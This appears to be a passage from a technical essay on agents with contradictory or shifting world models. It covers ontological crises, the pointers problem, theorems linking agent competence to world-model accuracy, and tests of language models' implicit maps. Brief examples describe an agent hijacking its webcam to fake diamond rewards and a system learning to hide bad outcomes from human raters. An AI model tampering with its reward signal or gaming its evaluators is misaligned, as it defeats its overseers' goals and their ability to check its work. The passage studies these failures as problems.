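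Demski's *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* proposes to do without complete worlds. In a framework that Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker developed, utilities attach directly to events, such as "the parcel arrives before noon". If two events *X* and *Y* exclude each other, the utility of "*X* or *Y*" is

$$U(X \vee Y) = \frac{P(X)\,U(X) + P(Y)\,U(Y)}{P(X) + P(Y)}$$

With the courier's contradictory credences, this formula gives an expected time of (0.7 × 10 + 0.5 × 40)/1.2 = 22.5 minutes for the bridge and 24/1.2 = 20 for the road. The credences add up to 1.2, so dividing by 1.2 makes each result an average. However, Jeffrey and Bolker assume coherent probabilities, so their framework suits an agent with an incomplete model better than one with a contradictory model. Demski prefers a version based on logical induction, which tolerates conflicting expectations as long as nobody can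 exploit them too easily. A reviewer commenting below the essay objects that it does not explain what language describes the events or how their utilities should change as the agent learns. This gap is serious because an agent that changes its model may also change the language it uses to describe events.

### Sensor readings, modelled objects and real objects

One way to keep a goal well defined is to make it about the agent's own observations. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent, considers every computable hypothesis about how its actions affect its inputs, which include a reward, and chooses the actions with the highest predicted reward. As de Blanc points out, the possible sequences of inputs stay the same whatever model the agent adopts. Such a goal also stays well defined when the model is inconsistent. If the courier's goal is to receive a signal meaning "delivered on time", two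 contradictory maps may imply that different routes will produce the signal, but the goal refers to the same signal under both maps.

The disadvantage is that the agent may find a way to get the signal without making the delivery. The tutorial *ontology identification* gives the example of trying to make AIXI fill the universe with diamond. Rewarding AIXI for seeing pictures of diamonds would not work, because it could build a machine that takes over its webcam and shows it the pictures. Levine describes a related theory in which a goal is a probability distribution over observations. Such a goal has the same limitation.

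The programmers could instead define the goal over objects in the agent's model. In the tutorial's example, they know about atoms but not about nuclei. They build an agent whose hypotheses are all simulations of classical atoms, and whose utility function counts the carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. When the agent sees the results of nuclear experiments, the simplest hypothesis it can form is that it lives in a universe of classical atoms containing an enormous computer, which simulates nuclear physics and sends the results to its webcam. It will then try to maximise diamond in the universe outside that computer. Letting the agent consider quantum universes would not help if nothing in them matched the utility function's definition of a carbon atom, because they would all score zero. The agent would then ignore the hypotheses that were almost certainly true and act on the tiny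 remaining chance that atoms are fundamental.

That agent has consistent beliefs and a fixed utility function. An inconsistent model adds further problems. If two parts of the courier's software store the same customer under different addresses, a utility function that counts deliveries in the model could count one parcel twice.

Finally, the goal could be about the real diamond or the real door, which the model only represents. Errors and contradictions in the model would then make the goal harder to achieve but wouldn't change it. But something has to connect the representation to the real object, and the agent can pursue that object only through its model.

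### Moving a goal to a new model

De Blanc uses the term "ontological crisis" for the problem an agent faces when it replaces the model in which its goal was defined. In his example, an agent has to keep a region at a certain temperature, where "temperature" means a certain movement of atoms. If the agent adopts a quantum model that does not include atoms, it can no longer evaluate its goal.

His solution is to translate the states of the new model into those of the old one. A function *φ* turns each new state *s* into a probability distribution over old states *r*, and the utility of the new state is the average utility of its translation:

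$$U_1(s) = \sum_{r} \varphi(r \mid s)\,U_0(r)$$

To find *φ*, de Blanc considers models with a finite number of hidden states. For each action *x*, a matrix *T^x* gives the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and a matrix *A* gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state. De Blanc also looks for a translation in the other direction, *φ*⁻¹, which need not be an exact inverse.

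A good pair of translations should allow each model to imitate the other. If we translate a new state into the old model, predict the result of an action there and translate the result back, we should get roughly what the new model predicts. The two models should also predict similar sensor readings. The method therefore minimises the total mismatch:

$$\sum_x D(T_1^x \,\|\, \varphi^{-1} T_0^x \varphi) + D(A_1 \,\|\, A_0\varphi) + \sum_x D(T_0^x \,\|\, \varphi T_1^x \varphi^{-1}) + D(A_0 \,\|\, A_1\varphi^{-1})$$

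Here *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly one probability distribution approximates another, added up over all the states.

De Blanc tested the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five places. In the best of ten searches, the method matched each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one, and translated the middle place into a roughly equal mixture of the two old middle places. The right end kept a utility of 1 and every other place had 0, as we would expect.

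This goal was easy to translate because the agent can recognise the right end. Suppose its goal had been to stand at the third place. In the old model, that place is both third from the left and one step from the right end, but in the new model these are different places. De Blanc's translation gives the fourth place, which is one step from the right end, a utility of 1 and the third place about 0.5, so the agent would go to the fourth. The original goal doesn't specify which description to follow, so the result depends on how the two models fit together.

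De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and notes that it would take too much computation for large models. It also requires both models to give proper probabilities. If an old model assigns probability 0.7 to "open" and 0.5 to "closed", and the new model assigns 0.5 to each, the divergence is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.7) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.5), or about −0.17. A perfect match scores 0, so the method would rate the incoherent predictions as better than a perfect match. If an agent's beliefs consist of several consistent fragments, we could apply the method to each fragment. But this might produce different utility functions over the new model, and the method provides no rule for choosing between them.

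### The pointers problem

Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* asks what a goal refers to even when an agent keeps the same world model. People mostly value latent variables, which are things they infer rather than observe directly, such as other people's happiness. They care about the real values of these variables, not just their own estimates. You may hope that someone who went missing ten years ago has had a happy life, even though you will never find out. But a latent variable is part of a model and may correspond to nothing in the world. If you want ghosts to be happy and there are no ghosts, it is unclear what would satisfy your wish.

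The pointers problem is to work out which things in the world, if any, correspond to the latent variables in an agent's model, and what "correspond" means. Wentworth thinks this is a central obstacle to building AI systems that help people get what they want. A system that used our model of the world would repeat our mistakes, but the things we value might not appear in a better model. Relying on our own estimates is also risky. If a system asks people to rank possible worlds from pictures, and they give low ranks to worlds where they notice pictures of mass graves, the system may learn to prefer worlds where mass killings stay out of the news.

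Wentworth's essay assumes an ideal agent with one causal model and coherent probabilities, so the problem it describes arises even without inconsistency. Inconsistency can make the problem worse because a contradictory model may contain several latent variables for one object, or one variable that combines information about several objects.

Some concepts are easier to match with the world. Wentworth argues that even an alien could recognise the pattern we call "tree", since examining one tree tells you something about others. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) looks for conditions that guarantee a match between the concepts of two Bayesian agents that make the same predictions about what they will observe but explain them with different latent variables. It proves that under certain conditions, one agent's latent variables must be a function of the other's, and that this holds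 approximately when the conditions are approximately met. Without further assumptions, no more general conditions can guarantee a translation between the agents' latent variables.

The theorems do not apply directly to the courier, because its two beliefs lead to different predictions about the bridge. They might still apply to the parts of its model where the predictions agree. The courier could then have a clear concept of a parcel or a customer despite its confusion about the bridge.

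### Choosing before the contradiction is resolved

An agent often has to act before anyone has corrected its beliefs. It could let one fragment decide, average over its fragments, or move to the nearest coherent credences. With the road at 20 minutes, the courier's results are as follows:

| Rule | Credence in "open" | Expected time by bridge | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First belief decides | 0.7 | 19 minutes | Bridge |
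| Second belief decides | 0.5 | 25 minutes | Road |
| Average with equal weights | 0.6 | 22 minutes | Road |
| Average with 90% of the weight on the first belief | 0.68 | 19.6 minutes | Bridge |
| Nearest coherent credences | 0.6 | 22 minutes | Road |

Letting one fragment decide works well if the agent tends to use its best beliefs for the task, but it does not help when both beliefs seem equally relevant. Averaging uses both beliefs, but somebody has to choose the weights. The courier takes the bridge if the first belief has more than five sixths of the weight. If one source has been right more often than the other, that would be a good reason to give its belief more weight.

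Averaging across fragments can also lead to an action that none of them would choose. Suppose one fragment is certain that the bridge is open and another that it is closed. A ferry runs only when the bridge is closed. Going to the ferry means a 15-minute trip if it is running and a 40-minute trip if it isn't. The first fragment would choose the bridge and the second would choose the ferry. With equal weights, the bridge averages 25 minutes and the ferry 27.5, so the courier takes the 20-minute road. This is a sensible way to limit the damage if either fragment could be right.

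If the courier moves to the nearest coherent credences instead of choosing weights, the result depends on how we measure distance. Minimising the largest change to either credence, or the sum of the squared changes, gives 0.6 and 0.4. De Bona and Staffel use a measure that corresponds to the total change. By that measure, every credence in "open" from 0.5 to 0.7 is equally near, as long as the two credences sum to 1. The courier could therefore adopt 0.7 and 0.3 and take the bridge, or 0.5 and 0.5 and take the road. The choice between these two minimal repairs has to depend on evidence about the bridge.

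Averaging also requires the fragments to describe outcomes in the same terms. The courier's two beliefs both lead to predictions in minutes. If one fragment had values for grid cells and another had values for street addresses, the courier would have to translate between cells and addresses before averaging the values.

New evidence can make a contradiction worse. *Approximate Coherentism and Luck* (2022) points out that Bayesian updating can leave an incoherent agent less coherent than before. For example, suppose the courier has these credences:

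- 0.02 that there is a flood and the bridge is open
- 0.04 that there is a flood and the bridge is closed
- 0.05 that there is a flood

The first two should add up to the third, and their sum is only 0.01 too high. If the courier learns that there is a flood and applies the usual formula, it divides the first two credences by 0.05. This gives 0.4 for "open" and 0.8 for "closed", which add up to 1.2.

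Repairing the credences before the flood would have avoided this, but the choice of repair would have mattered. Changing any one of the three credences by 0.01 is enough to make them coherent:

| Repair before the flood | Credence in "open" after learning of the flood | Expected time by bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Lower "flood and open" to 0.01 | 0.2 | 34 minutes |
| Raise "flood" to 0.06 | 1/3 | 30 minutes |
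| Lower "flood and closed" to 0.03 | 0.4 | 28 minutes |

If the road took 29 minutes during a flood, only the last repair would lead the courier to take the bridge. A tiny, apparently arbitrary adjustment can therefore change what an agent does much later, even though its goal stays the same.

### Deliver to Ward 3

In these examples, correcting a belief changes the courier's route but not its destination. Sometimes the destination also depends on the belief.

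Suppose the courier now works in a hospital, and its goal is "deliver to Ward 3". Its software has a single record for Ward 3, which contains a picture of a sign reading "Ward 3" and a location on the third floor, so the courier believes that the room with the sign is the room on the third floor. But the hospital has renumbered its wards. The sign is on the second floor, though many staff still call the third-floor ward "Ward 3". The courier's camera then sees the sign on the second floor, which contradicts the record, and an engineer splits the record in two. The courier's beliefs are now correct and its instruction has not changed, but the instruction no longer determines where the parcel should go.

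Philosophers have studied a similar problem with names. Camp (2002) uses the example of Fred, who buys an ant colony and names its big ant "Charley", unaware that there are two big ants. Frost-Arnold and Beebe, in *Confused Terms in Ordinary Language*, compare several theories of what such a name refers to. If we apply them to the sentence "the parcel is in Ward 3", as the courier understood it before the correction, they give different results:

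| Theory | Parcel is in the room with the sign | Parcel is in the car park |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences with confused names have no truth value | Neither true nor false | Neither true nor false |
| Simple sentences with confused names are false | False | False |
| The name partly refers to both rooms | Neither true nor false | False |
| Context decides which room each use refers to | Depends on the context | False, if the use refers to either room |
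| It is enough for the sentence to be true of one room | True (and also false, in a version that Lewis describes) | False |

The first theory, which Camp defends, implies that the courier's goal could be neither achieved nor missed. This seems too strong, because leaving the parcel in the car park would clearly be a failure. The theory of partial reference, which the philosopher Hartry Field introduced to deal with scientific terms, gives the right answer here. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Field held that when Newtonian physicists wrote "mass", the word partly referred to two quantities that relativity theory distinguishes. If he is right, a goal can have some definite content without a single target.

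Frost-Arnold and Beebe also asked 214 undergraduates to judge sentences about Charley. The students generally treated the name as able to refer to one or more ants, and tended to accept that Fred could say something true about the ant he was looking at. This is evidence against theories in which the name refers to nothing, at least for ordinary English. It is weaker evidence about what a record in a robot's software refers to.

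The courier's reasoning may be perfectly logical throughout. MacFarlane, in *The Logic of Confusion*, compares Fred's mind to a filing system in which one folder receives information from two sources, which is almost literally true of the courier. He suggests evaluating a confused person's claims from the perspective of each object in turn, and counting an argument as valid if it preserves truth from every perspective. Consider this argument:

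1. Ward 3 has the sign.
2. Ward 3 is on the third floor.
3. Therefore, the sign is on the third floor.

If "Ward 3" means the room with the sign, the second line is false. If it means the room on the third floor, the first line is false. Either way, the argument is valid but has a false premise, so the courier's mistake is not in its logic. Unnsteinsson (2016), in *Confusion is corruptive belief in false identity*, attributes this kind of confusion to a false, often implicit, belief about which things are identical. The engineer has corrected that belief, but the courier still needs a destination.

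### Stable wording and a stable target

Suppose the courier took its first 50 parcels to the third floor, because its planner used the location in the record. After the correction, it follows the sign to the second floor. Its goal now has a different target, although the wording is the same. If the engineer had instead replaced "Ward 3" with the third-floor room's identification number, the goal would have kept its original target despite the new wording. We therefore cannot tell whether a goal survived a correction just by checking whether the stored instruction changed.

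Past use might settle which room is the target. The 50 deliveries are evidence for the third floor, but they could have been 50 mistakes, and the picture in the record came from the second floor. Sometimes past use is evenly balanced. Radulescu (2026) describes a child who loves a teddy bear called "Bill" and doesn't know that her parent bought an identical bear and swaps the two every night so that they wear equally. If she learned the truth and asked for Bill, her past play with the bears would not favour either one.

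Matching the old and new models might not show which room the goal refers to either. In de Blanc's method, the terms for sensor readings would favour the room with the sign, while the terms for movement would favour the room the courier reaches by taking the lift to the third floor.

Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* suggests that, by default, if something you value turns out to consist of something else, you should value that instead. Someone who valued heat should not stop caring about it on learning that heat is the movement of particles. But this rule gives no clear answer if one word covered two different things, as when someone values "warmth" and then learns that chili peppers and fireplaces are warm in different ways. They might keep valuing both or decide that only one matters. Arbital adds that consistency cannot settle such questions, because an agent that abandons a value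 can be just as consistent as one that keeps it. The courier would be consistent if it delivered to the second floor, to the third floor or not at all.

Even a goal that seemed precise can leave such a choice open. The tutorial on ontology identification considers an agent that values diamond and learned about carbon before it learned about neutrons. It asks whether diamond made from carbon-14, which has two more neutrons than carbon-12, should count for that agent. The chemistry is nearly the same, so the answer depends on what the agent values about diamond. The tutorial compares this to people discovering chimpanzees and having to decide how far their concern for persons extends.

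The courier's instruction probably had a purpose. If the parcels contain medicine for patients on the second floor, they should go to the second floor. The dispatcher may also have had a particular room in mind, and the courier could ask. Suppose the courier has credence 0.8 that the dispatcher meant the room with the sign, going to the wrong room would waste 15 minutes, and asking takes 2. Going straight to the room with the sign has an expected delay of 0.2 × 15 = 3 minutes, so the courier should ask. At a credence of 0.9, the expected delay would be 1.5 minutes, so it should go without asking.

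Asking works only if the courier can identify the right person. The tutorial warns that an agent whose model has changed may no longer know what "programmer" refers to, and the courier's record for "the dispatcher" might combine two people who meant different wards. The dispatcher may also have copied "Ward 3" from a form without having a particular room in mind. If the parcel's purpose does not identify the room either, there may be no original target to recover, and sending the courier to either room would make its goal more definite than it was.

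## How accurate a world model must be for an agent to reach its goals

Even when the courier knows exactly which room it is looking for, it relies on its predictions to get there. A few wrong predictions may do no harm, but an agent that could reach any goal we gave it, however complicated, presumably could not be wrong about very much. Recent theorems connect an agent's success to the accuracy of its world model in this way. They limit contradictions only indirectly, because beliefs that are all close to the truth must be close to one another.

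### Reading predictions from choices

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) studies goal-conditioned agents, which receive a goal and choose each action based on that goal and everything that has happened so far. The simplest goals are to reach a certain state now, at the next step or eventually. These can be combined into a sequence, such as going to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher. A goal can also offer alternatives, such as repairing a machine or finding an engineer. The *depth* of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

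An agent's *failure rate*, δ, limits how far it can fall short of the best possible agent. If the best possible agent would achieve a goal with probability 0.8, an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 achieves it with probability at least 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Richens and colleagues assume that this limit holds for every goal up to a certain depth, but not that the agent is rational or has coherent credences.

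The method is to give the agent either-or goals. Suppose a drawbridge opens and closes at random, so that each attempt to cross it succeeds with the same probability. The courier meets its goal if it presses the left button and then gets across on at most 3 of its next 5 attempts, or if it presses the right button and then gets across on more than 3. After pressing a button, it can only make the attempts, so a competent courier will press the button for whichever result is more likely.

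We then repeat the question with other numbers in place of 3. If the true probability of getting across is 0.7, the chances are as follows:

| Number in the question | Chance of at most that many | Chance of more | Better button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.84 | Right |
| 3 | 0.47 | 0.53 | Right |
| 4 | 0.83 | 0.17 | Left |

The courier switches buttons at 4. The algorithm subtracts one half and divides by the 5 attempts, which gives an estimate of 3.5/5 = 0.7. This matches the true probability only by luck, since a true probability of 0.75 would have led to the same choices, but more attempts give a more precise estimate. By asking such questions about every action in every state, we can recover a complete model of how the world responds to the agent, without looking inside the agent.

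The theorem limits the error of these estimates. If *P* is the true probability of a transition (a particular result of a particular action in a particular state), *P̂* is the estimate and *n* is the maximum depth, then

$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For a transition with probability 0.5 and an agent with δ = 0, the limit on the model's error is √(0.5/10), or about 0.22, at depth 11, and about 0.07 at depth 101. Even a poor agent must have an accurate model if it can handle long enough goals. An agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible agent has the same limit of about 0.07 at depth 1,001.

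Rare events are an exception. If one crossing in a thousand damages the courier, the limit at depth 101 is 0.0045, more than four times the accident's probability, so the courier could treat the accident as impossible and still meet the theorem's conditions.

The theorem shows that the agent's choices contain enough information to reconstruct a model of the real world, but not that the agent consults such a model when it plans. Richens and colleagues also describe a variant that recovers the agent's own beliefs by assuming that the agent is competent according to its own world model. Because that variant assumes the agent has a single model, we cannot use it to determine whether the agent's beliefs are consistent.

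### Goals that need no model

Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent whose goals all lie one step ahead does not need a recoverable world model. Suppose the courier must reach the far bank on its next move, by bridge or by ferry. It only has to know which is more likely to work. If it chooses the bridge, the chances of success by bridge and by ferry might be 0.9 and 0.8, or 0.2 and 0.1. Even perfect performance on such goals puts no limit on any single probability.

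An agent with such goals could therefore contradict itself badly without any loss. Its credence in the bridge could be 0.9 on some days and 0.2 on others, as long as its credence in the ferry was always lower.

An agent's bets on what will happen after a series of actions can also fail to reveal its exact probabilities. At even odds, an agent with credence 0.6 that the bridge will be open makes the same bet as one with credence 0.7. In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) constructs two environments in which some of the probabilities differ but the best even-odds bet is the same for every possible prediction. Telling the environments apart would require other odds, such as a choice between betting on the bridge and entering a lottery with a 65% chance of winning.

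### A test with simulated agents

Richens and colleagues tried their method in a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions. Each agent explored at random for between 500 and 10,000 steps, built a model from what it saw and used the model to plan. The researchers then estimated the world's probabilities from the agents' choices alone. The average errors were:

| Steps of exploration | Goals of depth 10 | Goals of depth 50 | Goals of depth 600 |
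|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's conditions, but the method still worked well on average. Going beyond depth 50 made little difference, presumably because most of the remaining error was in the agents' own models. But each agent had only one model, so the experiment did not test what happens when an agent contradicts itself.

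Later work relaxes the conditions. Nayebi proves a similar theorem for agents with a low *average* failure rate, including agents that sometimes choose at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) also allows random choices, but requires a failure rate below one half. This limit is needed because an agent that tosses a coin to choose between the two buttons always does at least half as well as the best possible agent, yet its choices reveal nothing about its world model.

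### Competence in some places but not others

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) object in *World Models in Pieces* that no realistic agent is competent at every goal. Suppose an agent is 5% less likely than the best possible agent to achieve a certain goal. If it has to achieve that goal 14 times in a row, returning to the start each time, it will succeed less than half as often as the best agent, because 0.95^14 is about 0.49. With enough repetitions, its failure rate will exceed any limit below 1. Lu and colleagues prove this for every non-optimal agent whose choices depend only on its goal and the current state. This is consistent with the theorem of Richens and colleagues, which applies to goals up to a fixed depth, but it means an imperfect agent of this kind cannot keep the same failure rate as goals get longer.

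They therefore check an agent's accuracy one transition at a time. Their either-or goals ask for exactly *r* successes in *n* attempts or exactly *r* + 1. The second is more likely when the true probability is above (*r* + 1)/(*n* + 1), so the questions divide the range from 0 to 1 into *n* + 1 equal intervals. A perfect agent's answers show which interval contains the true probability, and the midpoint of that interval is wrong by at most half its width. For an agent with a failure rate δ below one half, the limit is

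$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \frac{1}{2(n+1)(1-2\delta)} + \frac{\delta}{1-2\delta}\,P(1-P)$$

With δ = 0, this gives 0.042 for *n* = 11 and 0.005 for *n* = 101. Lu and colleagues call *n* the goal depth when they state the theorem, but in their proof it is the number of attempts, and *n* attempts require a goal of depth 2*n* + 1. Here are the two limits at equal depths, for a transition with probability 0.5:

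| Goal depth | Attempts | Limit from Richens and colleagues | Limit from Lu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 5 | 0.22 | 0.083 |
| 23 | 11 | 0.15 | 0.042 |
| 101 | 50 | 0.071 | 0.0098 |
| 203 | 101 | 0.050 | 0.0049 |

The newer limit is much tighter for a perfect agent. But if the failure rate is 0.1, the newer limit's second term is 0.031 however deep the goals are, so the older limit is tighter for very deep goals.

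The procedure also certifies a transition only if its true probability lies in the range that the agent's choices imply, so someone must already have measured that probability, perhaps in a simulator. The procedure is therefore a way to audit an agent, and the certified estimates are accurate partly because of this check.

Outside the certified parts, fitting a model to the agent's behaviour can be misleading. Suppose an agent does badly at a set of goals, with a failure rate above γ, and we look for a model of the world in which the same behaviour would have a failure rate of at most δ. Lu and colleagues prove that any such model must misjudge the results of some action by more than

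$$\frac{(\gamma - \delta)\,V^*}{(2 - \delta)\,n}$$

where *V\** is the best possible chance of achieving the goal and *n* is its depth. For example, if an agent succeeds less than half the time at a goal of depth 10 that it could always have achieved, a model that makes its behaviour look perfect is wrong by more than 0.5/20 = 0.025 somewhere. An observer who assumed that the courier was competent and had one set of beliefs could therefore construct a tidy model that matched neither the city nor the courier's software.

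In their main experiment, Lu and colleagues trained ten agents in a world with 20 states and tested 100 transitions. With *n* = 100 and δ = 0.01, their limit exceeded the actual error by 0.0035 on average, while the older limit exceeded it by 0.053. However, only 7% of the transitions passed the check, compared with 40% when δ was 0.15.

Another experiment used a maze with 625 positions. The agent consistently fetched a key and opened a door by a nearly optimal route when both were at certified transitions. It often got stuck in loops when the objects were a pen and paper at transitions that had failed the check. Results from an Atari-based environment are harder to interpret. The average error was 0.053 with *n* = 100 and δ = 0.01, but the theorem's upper bound for a certified transition is 0.008. Either that average includes uncertified transitions or the check is less reliable than the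 theorem implies.

### What competence implies about contradictions

Neither Richens and colleagues nor Lu and colleagues apply their theorems to contradictory beliefs, so this argument is an inference from their results. Suppose we question the courier about the drawbridge twice, once when its planner uses the first belief (0.7) and once when it uses the second (0.5). If the courier is competent at both sets of goals, each estimate is within ε of the truth, so the two estimates are within 2ε of each other. For the same reason, its estimates for "open" and "closed" must add to between 1 − 2ε and 1 + 2ε. With no excess failure at depth 101, ε is at most 0.071, so the two estimates can differ by at most 0.14. The courier's beliefs are 0.2 apart, so it must be failing at some of these goals.

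We can work out which ones. Suppose the true probability is 0.7, and the courier must bet on getting across at most 6 times in 10 attempts or more than 6 times. "More than 6" has a 65% chance, and the courier chooses it when it uses its first belief. When it uses its second, it chooses "at most 6", which has a 35% chance. Nayebi shows that the failure rate on such a bet is

$$\delta = w \cdot \frac{|u_L - u_R|}{\max(u_L, u_R)}$$

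where *w* is the probability of choosing the worse option and *u_L* and *u_R* are the two options' chances of success. If the courier uses each belief half the time, its failure rate is 0.5 × 0.30/0.65, or 23%. With 100 attempts and a threshold of 60, the chances are about 98% and 2%, and the failure rate rises to 49%. The same contradiction does more harm as the goals get longer.

The formula also works in reverse. If an agent has a failure rate of 5% on a bet where the better option is at least 75% likely to succeed, it chooses the worse option at most 7.5% of the time. Any contradictory beliefs it has can therefore rarely affect that choice.

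Contradictions that affect no tested goal, such as those in the courier's messages to customers, can be any size. Nayebi argues more generally that an agent needs only the structure its tasks test in order to be competent. Two earlier examples fit this. People in the wormhole maze followed paths without error but pointed in contradictory directions when they had to take shortcuts, and the language models navigated well even though the maps implied by their answers were impossible. Broad competence therefore limits inconsistency only in the parts of the world model that an agent's goals depend on.

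### How errors in a model become errors in a plan

So far we have reasoned from competence to accuracy. We can also reason from accuracy to competence, using the *simulation lemma*, which *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) credits to Kearns and Singh. It bounds the harm that an inaccurate model can do. In the simple version that Lu and colleagues use, if a model's single-step predictions are never off by more than Δ, its estimate of the probability that an *n*-step plan will succeed is off by at most *n*Δ. This is because each step adds at most Δ to the probability that the predicted and actual events diverge.

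An agent that picks the plan with the best predicted chance of reaching its goal may overrate that plan and underrate a better one. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) shows that the chosen plan's true chance can therefore be lower than the best plan's by up to twice the prediction error. If each step's prediction is off by at most 0.01, the predicted chance for a 10-step plan is off by at most 0.1, so the chosen plan is at most 0.2 worse than the best one. For 100-step plans, the limit on the error is 1, which guarantees nothing because a chance always lies between 0 and 1.

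If the agent earns a reward at every step, the errors add up faster, because the agent must predict more rewards and its later predictions are worse. With rewards between 0 and 1 and the same error of 0.01 per step, the predicted total can be off by 0.01 + 0.02 + … + 0.10 = 0.55 over 10 steps and by about 50 over 100 steps. The survey gives a limit on this total error that grows with the square of the planning horizon, and reports that some researchers use a learned model for fewer than 10 steps at a time.

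These are worst cases. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) derives a limit that grows less than proportionally with the model's error and can't be tightened, even by a constant factor. *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) suggests that when long predictions go badly wrong in practice, the cause is often the one-step predictions themselves. For example, if a bridge is open half the time, a model that must give a single prediction might predict a half-open bridge, which never occurs.

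Another inference from the lemma is that a contradiction in an agent's world model weakens the guarantee only through the inaccuracy it involves. The proof compares the model with the world one step at a time, so the predictions for different steps do not have to come from the same model. A courier that used one map for the first half of a journey and a conflicting map for the second half would have the same guarantee as one that used a single map throughout, provided that each map was within Δ of the truth wherever it was used.

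### Errors that make no difference

The simulation lemma treats all errors alike, but some don't affect any decision. Suppose the bridge is open half the time, closed for repairs 40% of the time and closed by floods 10% of the time. If the courier's model swaps the probabilities of repairs and floods, each is off by 30 percentage points, but the expected time by the bridge is still 25 minutes because both closures cause the same delay.

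Grimm (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, turns this observation into a definition. Planning programs often estimate the value of a state by adding the immediate reward to the expected value of the next state, a calculation called a Bellman update:

$$(\mathcal{T}_\pi v)(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\left[r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,v(s')\right]$$

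Here *π* is the policy, *r* is the reward, *p* gives the probabilities of the next state, *v* assigns a value to each state and *γ* reduces the weight of later rewards. Two models are *value equivalent* for a set of policies and value functions if they give the same result for every policy and value function in the set. The courier's two accounts of the closures are value equivalent as long as a closed bridge delays the courier by 40 minutes, whatever the reason for the closure.

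Grimm argues that an agent with limited memory should learn a model that is accurate about value instead of trying to copy the world. Grimm also argues that this explains the success of several programs, including MuZero, which plays games by planning with a learned model. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) likewise allows a world model to leave out whatever is not useful for prediction and decisions.

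Two parts of the courier's software could therefore disagree about why the bridge is closed without affecting any delivery. But this depends on the courier's goals and options. If it gained access to a boat that could not sail during floods, the two explanations would lead to different choices. As we add goals, fewer models remain equivalent to the true one. The theorem of Richens and colleagues implies that an agent that must achieve every goal up to a large depth needs a model that is close to the truth about all but rare events.

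### Where the assumptions fail

Richens and colleagues assume that the world has a finite number of states, that the agent always sees the current state, that the probabilities never change, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. A real courier cannot see from across town whether the bridge is open, the chance that it is open varies with the season, and a courier that drives into the river cannot try again. Richens and colleagues expect accurate models to be even harder to learn in realistic settings, but they have not proved a version of the theorem for those settings.

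Later work has made the most progress in removing the assumption that the agent sees everything. Cifuentes extends the theorem to agents that see only part of the world, or none of it. A blind agent can wander at random until it has made the required attempts, so it only needs to know which button to press first. The result requires goals to be defined by what actually happens, so the agent may achieve a goal without realising it. If the goals concern only what the agent observes, it doesn't need to know the underlying world. Nayebi's theorems for partly hidden worlds therefore recover predictions about future observations, not the hidden states behind them.

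These goals also have no deadlines. Cifuentes notes that if delays were penalized, wandering at random would no longer be the best strategy, and the theorem for partly hidden worlds might be false. The theorem may therefore not cover the courier's goal, which is to deliver quickly.

Finally, the theorems assume that we know the agent's goal because we gave it that goal. Lu and colleagues point out that when an agent does badly on a transition, its world model may be wrong or it may have planned badly. Outside a test, the agent may also have an accurate model and be using it to pursue a different goal.

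## Tests of consistency in language models

We stipulated the courier's two credences, but researchers have to infer a language model's beliefs from its outputs or from the activity inside its neural network. These two kinds of evidence can support different conclusions, as they did for a model that learned to give taxi directions.

### Taxi routes through Manhattan

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers, the kind of neural network behind most language models, on taxi routes in Manhattan, a network of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training example gave an origin, a destination and a list of turns, such as "north, east, northeast". The models were not given a map and learned only to predict the next turn. One model learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes with some random variation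 in the length of each street, and a third from random walks.

All three models did very well by the usual standards. On new pairs of origins and destinations, between 96% and 99% of their routes were valid, and 97% of the first model's routes were the shortest possible. Almost every turn the models predicted was legal.

However, a program can predict legal moves with little information about the game. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random will choose a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because the columns are rarely full.

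They therefore derived two stricter tests from the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a result from the 1950s about systems with a finite number of states. The theorem implies that for any two different states, some sequence of moves is possible from one but not from the other. For the taxis, a state is an intersection together with a destination. The tests are as follows:

- Compression: if two routes lead to the same state, the model should allow the same continuations after both.
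- Distinction: if two routes lead to different states, the continuations the model allows should differ in the same way as on the real map.

A continuation counts as allowed if the model gives every turn in it a probability above 1%. In the distinction test, precision is the share of the model's differences that are real, and recall is the share of real differences that the model finds.

| Training routes | Compression | Distinction (precision) | Distinction (recall) |
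|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, with variation | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| A perfect model | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The compression test measures consistency directly, because a model fails it by giving conflicting answers about where a taxi can go from the same place. The distinction test also measures accuracy, because a model that always treated two intersections as the same one could be consistent and still fail it.

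Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map that the random-walk model's routes implied. Their program used real streets wherever it could and added new ones only when a route required them. The resulting map had streets labelled "northwest" that ran east, and streets that could only exist as flyovers above others. When the researchers added random mistakes to correct routes at the same rate as the model's mistakes, the map was much closer to the real one, so the model's errors were not just random.

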